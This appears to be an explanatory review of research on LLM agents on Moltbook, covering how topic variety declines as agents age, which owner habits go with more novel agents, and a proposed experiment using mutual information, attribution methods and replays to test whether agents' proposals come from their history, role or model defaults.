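A week is too short to show whether agents run out of topics. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments from Moltbook's first five months. They focused on 30,076 agents that were active for at least 15 days on a fairly regular schedule. Like Jiang and colleagues, they compared texts by meaning, but measured distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity.

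The researchers used two main measures of novelty, both calculated weekly. The first is how varied an agent's output is, measured as the average distance between all pairs of its texts. The second is how distinctive the agent is, measured as the average distance between each of its texts and the five closest texts by other agents. An agent that writes about slugs, tax law and opera in the same week is varied, but it is distinctive only if other agents are not writing similar things. An agent that posts only about slugs may be distinctive without being varied.

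Agents scored much lower than people on both measures. Within a week, the texts of an average Reddit user in the comparison were 0.79 apart, and those of an average agent were 0.49 apart. Two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart on the same scale. Distinctiveness averaged 0.50 for people and 0.32 for agents. These distances also reflect length, genre and a model's characteristic phrasing, so they somewhat exaggerate the difference in topics.

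Agents' output also became less varied as they aged. The first measure fell by 0.013 per week over an agent's first four weeks, a little under 3% of its average level. A site-wide change, such as an update to a popular model, could have caused this, so Lai and colleagues also compared older and newer agents in the same week. The older agents' output was still less varied, by about 0.010 for each week of age. Reddit users' writing did not become less varied over the same period.

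The evidence that agents grew more alike is weaker. Distinctiveness fell by only 0.0024 per week, and in the same-week comparison the estimate was compatible with no change. Among agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% became less varied, but only 45% became less distinctive.

This difference fits the effect of a growing history somewhat better than a return to default topics, but Lai and colleagues did not test either explanation. If agents were using up their owners' material and falling back on defaults, agents that ran on the same model should have become noticeably more alike, unless they were close to their defaults from the start, which is possible. A growing history would narrow each agent in its own direction, because its notes fill up with its earlier subjects and other agents' comments keep bringing those subjects back. In one run log hosted by ChatBotKit, for example, an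 agent on a scheduled visit found five notifications about two posts and answered comments on its own posts.

### Owners of the less repetitive agents

About 12.7% of agents stayed both varied and distinctive, ranking in the top fifth on both measures. To find out what these agents' owners did, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, some with highly novel agents and some with more typical ones, and surveyed 53 others.

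The interviewed owners of varied agents tended to care about novelty for its own sake and to give their agents a wide range of material. One avoided giving his agent a narrow task and discussed books and personal experiences with it at length, which he called giving it a "library card". Another started his agent on food affordability and widened its scope to finance when its replies became repetitive. An owner whose agent was among the less varied said he didn't much care what it wrote as long as it earned approval on the site and nobody flagged it as spam.

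Distinctive agents tended to have owners who gave them unusual material. One owner gave his agent theology, an invented religion and slug biology, and advised others to "feed it something that is not about AI", because otherwise agents end up writing about agents for other agents. Two agents with broad but familiar material, such as current events, history and philosophy, were among the most varied on the site but only slightly more distinctive than average.

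The survey partly agrees with the interviews. Among owners of more varied agents, 24 of 35 judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 7 of 18 owners of less varied agents. The two groups were about equally likely to change their agent's set-up every week. In their latest change, 13 of 33 owners of more varied agents had altered the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 1 of 17 owners of less varied agents, who had more often changed the agent's stored notes or memory. With groups this small and many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance.

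None of this shows that owners' habits caused the novelty. Lai and colleagues chose which owners to interview by how novel their agents were, and told several that their agent had stood out, which may have encouraged those owners to emphasise originality. Owners may also come to value variety because their agents already produce it. The choice of model could also explain the link, since owners who experiment with several models may care more about originality and also get more varied text. A narrow task reduces variety almost by definition. To test for causation, researchers could ask randomly chosen owners to add new material and see whether their agents' range increased.

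In weeks when a community had a larger share of novel agents than usual, the other agents' posts there were also more varied, by 0.34% for each additional percentage point of novel agents. The novel agents might have given the others new ideas, or an outside event might have given everyone in the community more to write about.

Even an agent whose posts stay varied for months may not be choosing its own topics. One agent, whose owner used Moltbook for promotion, wrote "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", which would mean it chose the angle but not the subject. It may only have been repeating the description of its role in its files. Moltbook also doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so some of the most original posts in the data could be the work of people.

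## How to test whether a proposal comes from history, role or the model's defaults

On Moltbook, outsiders could not see what text an agent had received before it posted, so Li relied on indirect clues such as posting times. Someone who runs the agents can change one part of the context at a time and see whether the topics change.

No published study appears to have carried out all of the experiment proposed below, although researchers have used several of its parts separately. Alisch and colleagues came closest when they swapped personas and memories between agents, but they did not measure which projects the agents proposed. Three parts have no clear precedent: counting proposals after a neutral wake-up message, comparing proposed topics across a full grid of histories and roles, and changing a group's transcript step by step to find out which feature matters.

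### Setting up the agents

Suppose one copy of a model has spent a week repairing a website, and another copy has spent a week planning a park clean-up. The experimenter also writes two roles, critic and organiser. Neither agent should have a role while it builds up its history, because an agent with a role writes its notes in character, and swapping the notes would then also swap part of the role.

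The experimenter saves each agent's notes, conversation record and settings, then runs every test on a fresh copy. Alisch and colleagues did this at scheduled times so their tests could not affect the running world. They also ran an open model on their own hardware, since a company can update a commercial model without notice. With a commercial model, running the conditions in random order would at least spread the effect of an update across all of them. The agents should not be able to edit their own role files, a restriction Wilson and colleagues used on Moltbook.

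### Whether the agent proposes anything

The first stage measures initiation. The scaffold sends each copy a message such as "You have a turn. You can write a message, use your tools or end the turn." If the copy ends the turn, the scaffold sends no reminder. The messages in Wilson and colleagues' study would not suit this stage because they included an instruction to engage. Even this neutral message suggests some actions, so the experimenter should use several wordings and vary the order of the options.

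A proposal counts if it names something to do that no text in the context had asked for. Finishing an old task or answering another agent's question does not count. The test measures the share of wake-ups that lead to a proposal. Counting proposals per group would make large groups look more inventive than they are. If ten agents each wake once per round and independently make a proposal on 5% of their wake-ups, the chance of at least one proposal in a given round is 40%.

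In the main comparison, each copy should get only one wake-up, because a proposal stays in the context and influences later turns. A separate run with many wake-ups can show whether proposals become more or less common over time.

Alisch and colleagues provide some evidence that history affects whether an agent acts. Their agents got a turn after 30 minutes without activity and could end it without doing anything. By the end of one run, the authoritarian agent had fallen silent, and it took no actions in the next 24 hours, while an ordinary agent took 49. A copy of the ordinary agent that kept its own persona but received the silent agent's memory and conversation record also took none. In the reverse swap, the authoritarian agent took four. The test used only one pair of agents, and most actions on a social platform are not proposals.

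Roles may also affect initiation. The researchers made further swaps between two more active agents. Across all the swaps, exchanging personas moved an agent's number of actions roughly halfway towards the other's, and exchanging memories and conversation records had about the same effect. Only exchanging memories and records made an agent's written reasoning more like the other's. These averages are rough because they come from six cases, but they suggest that how often an agent acts and what it writes about can have different causes.

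### Which topic the agent chooses

In the second stage, every copy gets the same open question, such as "What should we work on next?" Everyone has to answer, so the topics do not come only from the agents that were most likely to speak up. The experimenter combines each history with each role and includes versions with neither:

| | No role | Critic | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | Blank context | Role only | Role only |
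| Website history | History only | Both | Both, with the role swapped |
| Park history | History only | Both, with the role swapped | Both |

An agent that starts as the website critic gets another agent's history in the park row and another agent's role in the organiser column.

Proposals should differ between rows if history affects them, and between columns if the written role does. The model's default topics should appear about equally often in all nine cells, with the blank cell as the baseline.

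Changing only one thing at a time, as Wilson and colleagues did, could miss combined effects. A critic with website notes might propose a security audit, while a critic with park notes might have nothing to audit and propose a default topic instead. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a combined effect in repeated two-player games. They tested each combination of the partner's last move and a message that stressed either mutual benefit or the partner's own interest. The message's effect on a model's tendency to repeat its moves depended on the partner's last move.

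The rows also differ in length, because a blank context contains far less text than a week of notes. A further control replaces the history with unrelated text of the same length. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used this method to test how one agent's arguments affect another. Agents endorsed their own earlier positions less after a real counterargument than after neutral filler, so the extra text alone did not explain the change.

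Using one model for both agents avoids another complication. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that instruction-tuned models are more certain about what comes next when reading text they generated than when reading another model's. Swapping histories between Claude and Gemini might therefore make their topics more varied simply because each model was reading the other's text, whatever its subject matter.

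Roles that develop without written instructions need their own test. Suppose the website agent spent its week checking other agents' work. The experimenter could replace that work in its notes with checking volunteer lists for the park, which would change the subject but keep the same pattern of activity. If the agent still proposed an audit, its past checking would explain the proposal better than the subject it had worked on.

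### Labelling the topics

A labeller then has to assign each answer a topic without knowing which context produced it. Before the labelling starts, the experimenter should draw up a fixed list of topics from pilot runs and remove agent names and phrases such as "as I noted on Monday" from the answers. The topic may still reveal the history, since an agent that proposes a guide to website repairs has probably worked on a website, but the fixed list limits how much the labeller's expectations can affect the result.

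Qian used a similar method to rate how strongly agents agreed with each other. The judge was a language model from a different family, without access to the agents' own labels or the instructions that had set their tone. Its ratings matched the agents' labels for 82% to 92% of replies, depending on the group. Mismatches were more common for some labels than others, and the judge rated 19% to 28% of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement. A topic labeller could be similarly reliable overall but poor at separating two particular topics, so human checks should report agreement for each topic.

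### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it can measure how much an agent's history or role reveals about the topic it will choose. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *T* is the topic and *X* is the part of the context that the experimenter varied, then:

I(T; X) = Σ p(t, x) log₂ [ p(t, x) / (p(t) p(x)) ]

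The sum covers every combination of topic and context. p(t, x) is the share of all runs that had context *x* and produced topic *t*, while p(t) and p(x) are the overall shares of that topic and that context. The result is 0 if each topic makes up the same share of runs in every context.

The following invented example uses two histories, two roles and 100 runs per combination. The labeller sorts the answers into topic A and everything else.

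| Runs that chose topic A | Role 1 | Role 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 85 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| History 2 | 25 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about the topic before one knows the context, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

1. Topic A appears in half of all runs, so the uncertainty before knowing anything is 1 bit.
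2. Under history 1, topic A appears in 80% of runs. The uncertainty is then −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. It is the same under history 2, where the share is 20%.
3. History therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the topic.
4. Under role 1, topic A appears in 55% of runs, and under role 2 in 45%. The uncertainty is about 0.993 bits in both cases, so role carries only 0.007 bits.

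Mutual information measures association, but here the experimenter assigned each copy's history and role, so the association reflects an effect of the context. Knowing both the history and the role still leaves about 0.71 bits of uncertainty, which comes from the model's random sampling.

If a proposal came only from the model's defaults, its count would be the same in every cell. For example, if topic A appeared in 85 of 100 runs in each of the four cells, history and role would each provide 0 bits of information about whether the agent proposes it. Topic A should also appear in about 85% of runs with a blank context. The wording of the open question might itself favour topic A, so the experimenter would need to reword it and repeat the test before attributing the result to the model's defaults.

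The role effect looks smaller in bits than in percentage points. Changing the history shifts the share of topic A by 60 percentage points and changing the role shifts it by 10, a ratio of six to one. In bits, the ratio is nearly forty to one, because mutual information grows roughly with the square of the difference when effects are small. A report of the results should include both measures.

History and role can also affect the topic only in combination. Suppose history 1 with role 1 and history 2 with role 2 always produce topic A, and the other two combinations never do. History and role each provide 0 bits of information about whether the agent will propose topic A, but together they provide 1 bit. The calculation should therefore also treat each combination as a separate context.

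### How many runs and how many histories

With many topics, chance alone produces some mutual information. For *k* topics, *m* contexts and *N* runs, the expected amount when the context has no effect is roughly:

(k − 1)(m − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 30 topics, two histories and 400 runs, the chance level is about 0.05 bits, seven times the role effect in the example. To find it in real data, the experimenter can randomly reassign the history labels many times and recalculate the result each time.

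To detect a difference of *d* between two conditions 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about:

n ≈ 15.7 p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the typical share of runs that choose the topic. If *p* is 50%, 100 runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390. The 10-point role effect in the example has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points, even after combining both histories. Detecting rare proposals in the first stage also takes many runs. An agent that makes no proposals in 100 independent wake-ups could still have an underlying rate of up to about 3%.

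A large number of runs cannot make up for a small number of histories. Testing a thousand copies of the website agent would measure the effect of that week of notes precisely, but would show little about histories in general. Alisch and colleagues tested 20 recipients at ten points in time each and treated each recipient's average as one observation, so that repeated tests of the same agent did not count as independent evidence. But they had only one donor, and they name variation between donors as the main thing left to test. With 1,600 runs, it would be better to test 20 pairs of histories with 20 runs in each of the four cells than one pair with 400 runs per cell.

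### Giving a lone agent the group's transcript

The grid leaves out the number of agents. To test its effect, an experimenter could have ten copies of the model work together for a day, then ask one of them the open question. The experimenter would save the exact context of that call and give it to a single copy of the model while no other agents are running.

The two calls must have the same distribution of topics, because the weights, context and sampling settings are identical and the number of agents is not a separate input. Over many runs, the topics can differ only by chance unless something else has changed:

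- **Format.** The proof in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* assumes that the single program uses each agent's instructions as the system message. The paper's practical version instead adds them to the end of the conversation, as if a user had written them. It performed about as well as the group on the benchmarks, but equal performance does not guarantee equal topics. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B was more certain about what came next when the same text appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Pasting a group's log into one long user message therefore creates a different context.
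- **Timing.** In a live group, another agent may answer the question first, and its answer then enters the context.
- **Tools.** A lone agent may send a message and get no reply, or search for a shared file that no longer exists.
- **Model.** The provider may have updated the model between the two tests.

An exact copy is mainly a check on the set-up, since theory predicts the result in advance. Changing the transcript step by step is more informative:

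| Context for the open question | What a difference from the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| Blank | Starting point |
| Unrelated text as long as the group's log | The amount of text matters |
| The log of one agent that worked alone for the same number of model calls | A record of work matters |
| The group's log, with every message credited to the agent itself | The group produced different content |
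| The group's log as one member received it | Knowing that others wrote the messages matters |
| A live group | Timing, tools or shared files matter |

Lorè and colleagues used similar steps to study messages in their games. Players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time when they could exchange a sentence before each move. The content, the partner's name or the mere presence of extra text could have caused this difference, so they replayed the same decisions with seven versions of the message. Some credited the partner's words to the player or the player's words to the partner, and others used unrelated text with or without the partner's label.

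The lone agent should receive only what one member of the group could see, not the group's full record. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses mutual information to argue that access to the full record cannot be a disadvantage in principle. Messages between agents derive from that record, so they cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the record does. *PACE* (2026) adds the conditions that the total amount of reasoning must be the same and that the single agent must reason as well over a long context as over a short one. The argument concerns questions with a correct answer. An open question has none, so seeing the full record could change the topic the agent proposes without making it better or worse.

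### Tracing one proposal to earlier text

The grid can show that history matters on average, but not which note led to a particular proposal. Methods of context attribution try to answer that question. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines such a method as a function that takes a model's parameters, its response and the parts of its context, and gives each part a score for its importance to the response. A simple way to get the scores is to leave out one part at a time:

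score(s) = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without s)

Here *R* is the response, *C* is the full context and *s* is the part left out. If removing Monday's note makes the response a quarter as likely, the note's score is log 4, or about 1.4.

This method can miss a source that appears twice. If two notes describe the same broken login page, removing either one may have little effect because the other is still there. *ContextCite* (2024) instead removes random sets of parts many times and fits a model that predicts the effect of each removal. Another approach needs less computation and uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that averaging these weights is unreliable, so its method learns from removal experiments which weights to use.

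A single attribution pass also tends to stop too early. Suppose an agent fails to log in on Monday, writes a note about it on Tuesday and proposes a troubleshooting guide on Friday. A single pass may find Tuesday's note but miss Monday's error message. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) attributes the proposal to earlier messages, then those messages to still earlier ones, until it reaches text from a user or the system. This method found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for a single pass.

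The method would probably do less well on proposals. The test conversations were mostly airline and retail customer service, and the researchers mainly traced specific facts such as dates and amounts, which are easier to recognise in earlier text than ideas are. Language models also produced the reference answers, with some human checking. A topic that comes from the model's defaults has no source in the context, but a method that ranks earlier messages will still rank one of them first.

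Attribution is therefore best used to find candidate causes, which the experimenter can then test by changing the text and running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for failures by resampling one step of an agent's run and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reviews several methods, including one for groups of agents that keeps the history before a decision fixed, tries alternative messages from one agent and measures the effect on the result.

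Where the rerun starts affects what the test measures. If the experimenter deletes Monday's error message from Friday's context, Tuesday's note still mentions the error, so the test measures only the message's direct effect. Rerunning the week from Monday without the error also removes its effect on later notes. But each rerun also varies by chance, so the experimenter needs to compare many reruns with the error to many without it.

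### Asking agents for their reasons

Asking an agent why it chose a topic takes much less compute than rerunning the agent, but the answer is weak evidence because the agent generates it from text that already contains the topic. Qian cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that models' explanations do not necessarily reveal what influenced their responses.

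Qian's results show that agents' statements about themselves can differ widely from their choices. Agents reported strong agreement with a partner in 71% to 96% of replies when they were instructed to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when the instructions were hostile. Yet in every group, their final answers to the original question matched their initial ones in over 90% of comparisons. An agent that calls a proposal excellent in a group chat may therefore not have changed its own choice.

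Even when a model reports accurately on its own behaviour, the report may not come from the process that produced the behaviour. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's tests, models relied on one internal mechanism to report that someone else had written the start of their answer, while a different mechanism made them more certain when they continued their own text.

The experiment can test how reliable agents' explanations of their choices are. After an agent proposes a topic, the experimenter asks a separate copy of the agent which note influenced the choice, then removes that note and repeats the open question many times. If 80% of agents credit Monday's note, but removing it reduces the topic's share only from 70% to 65%, the explanations greatly overstate the note's influence. They could still help the experimenter decide which notes to remove first.

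A language model that judges a transcript of other agents has a similar limitation. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a method in which a judge reads a group's messages and decides whether the task would have succeeded without certain agents (the paper includes the full prompt). The judge is predicting the result of a run that never took place, so its answer cannot replace actually running the task without those agents.

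### Whether the agent works on its proposal

A third stage checks whether the choice affects what the agent does later. Each copy gets 40 more turns, and the scaffold does not repeat the chosen topic. Halfway through, the experimenter offers a different task, then compares the share of turns spent on the original proposal before and after that offer.

Agents in the AI Village often continued projects recorded in their memories, so their persistence may depend more on the record than on having chosen the project. An experimenter can test this by giving other copies of an agent a false note saying that they chose the same topic. If those copies work on it for just as long, the note is enough to explain the persistence. If the copies that did choose the topic persist longer, something else in their context must be contributing, such as the reasoning they wrote before choosing. Removing that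 reasoning would show whether it contributes.

### The objection that every output has a prompt

Every output in this experiment responds to a prompt, since even the blank context contains a question. One could conclude that no proposal is spontaneous and there is nothing to test.

The experiment compares possible causes of a proposal rather than looking for a proposal without a cause. A message that is identical in every condition cannot explain a difference between conditions. In the invented example, all 400 runs had the same open question, but topic A appeared in 80% of runs with one history and 20% with the other. The question explains why each agent proposed something, while the history explains most of the difference in what they proposed.

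The objection does limit what the results can show about any single condition. If agents make a proposal after 5% of wake-ups with one wording and 30% with another, neither figure is the model's natural rate of initiative. Default topics also depend on the wording of the question, as the differences between Kwon and Zou's prompts showed. Rates and defaults are comparable between studies only if the studies use the same messages, so researchers should publish their messages in full.
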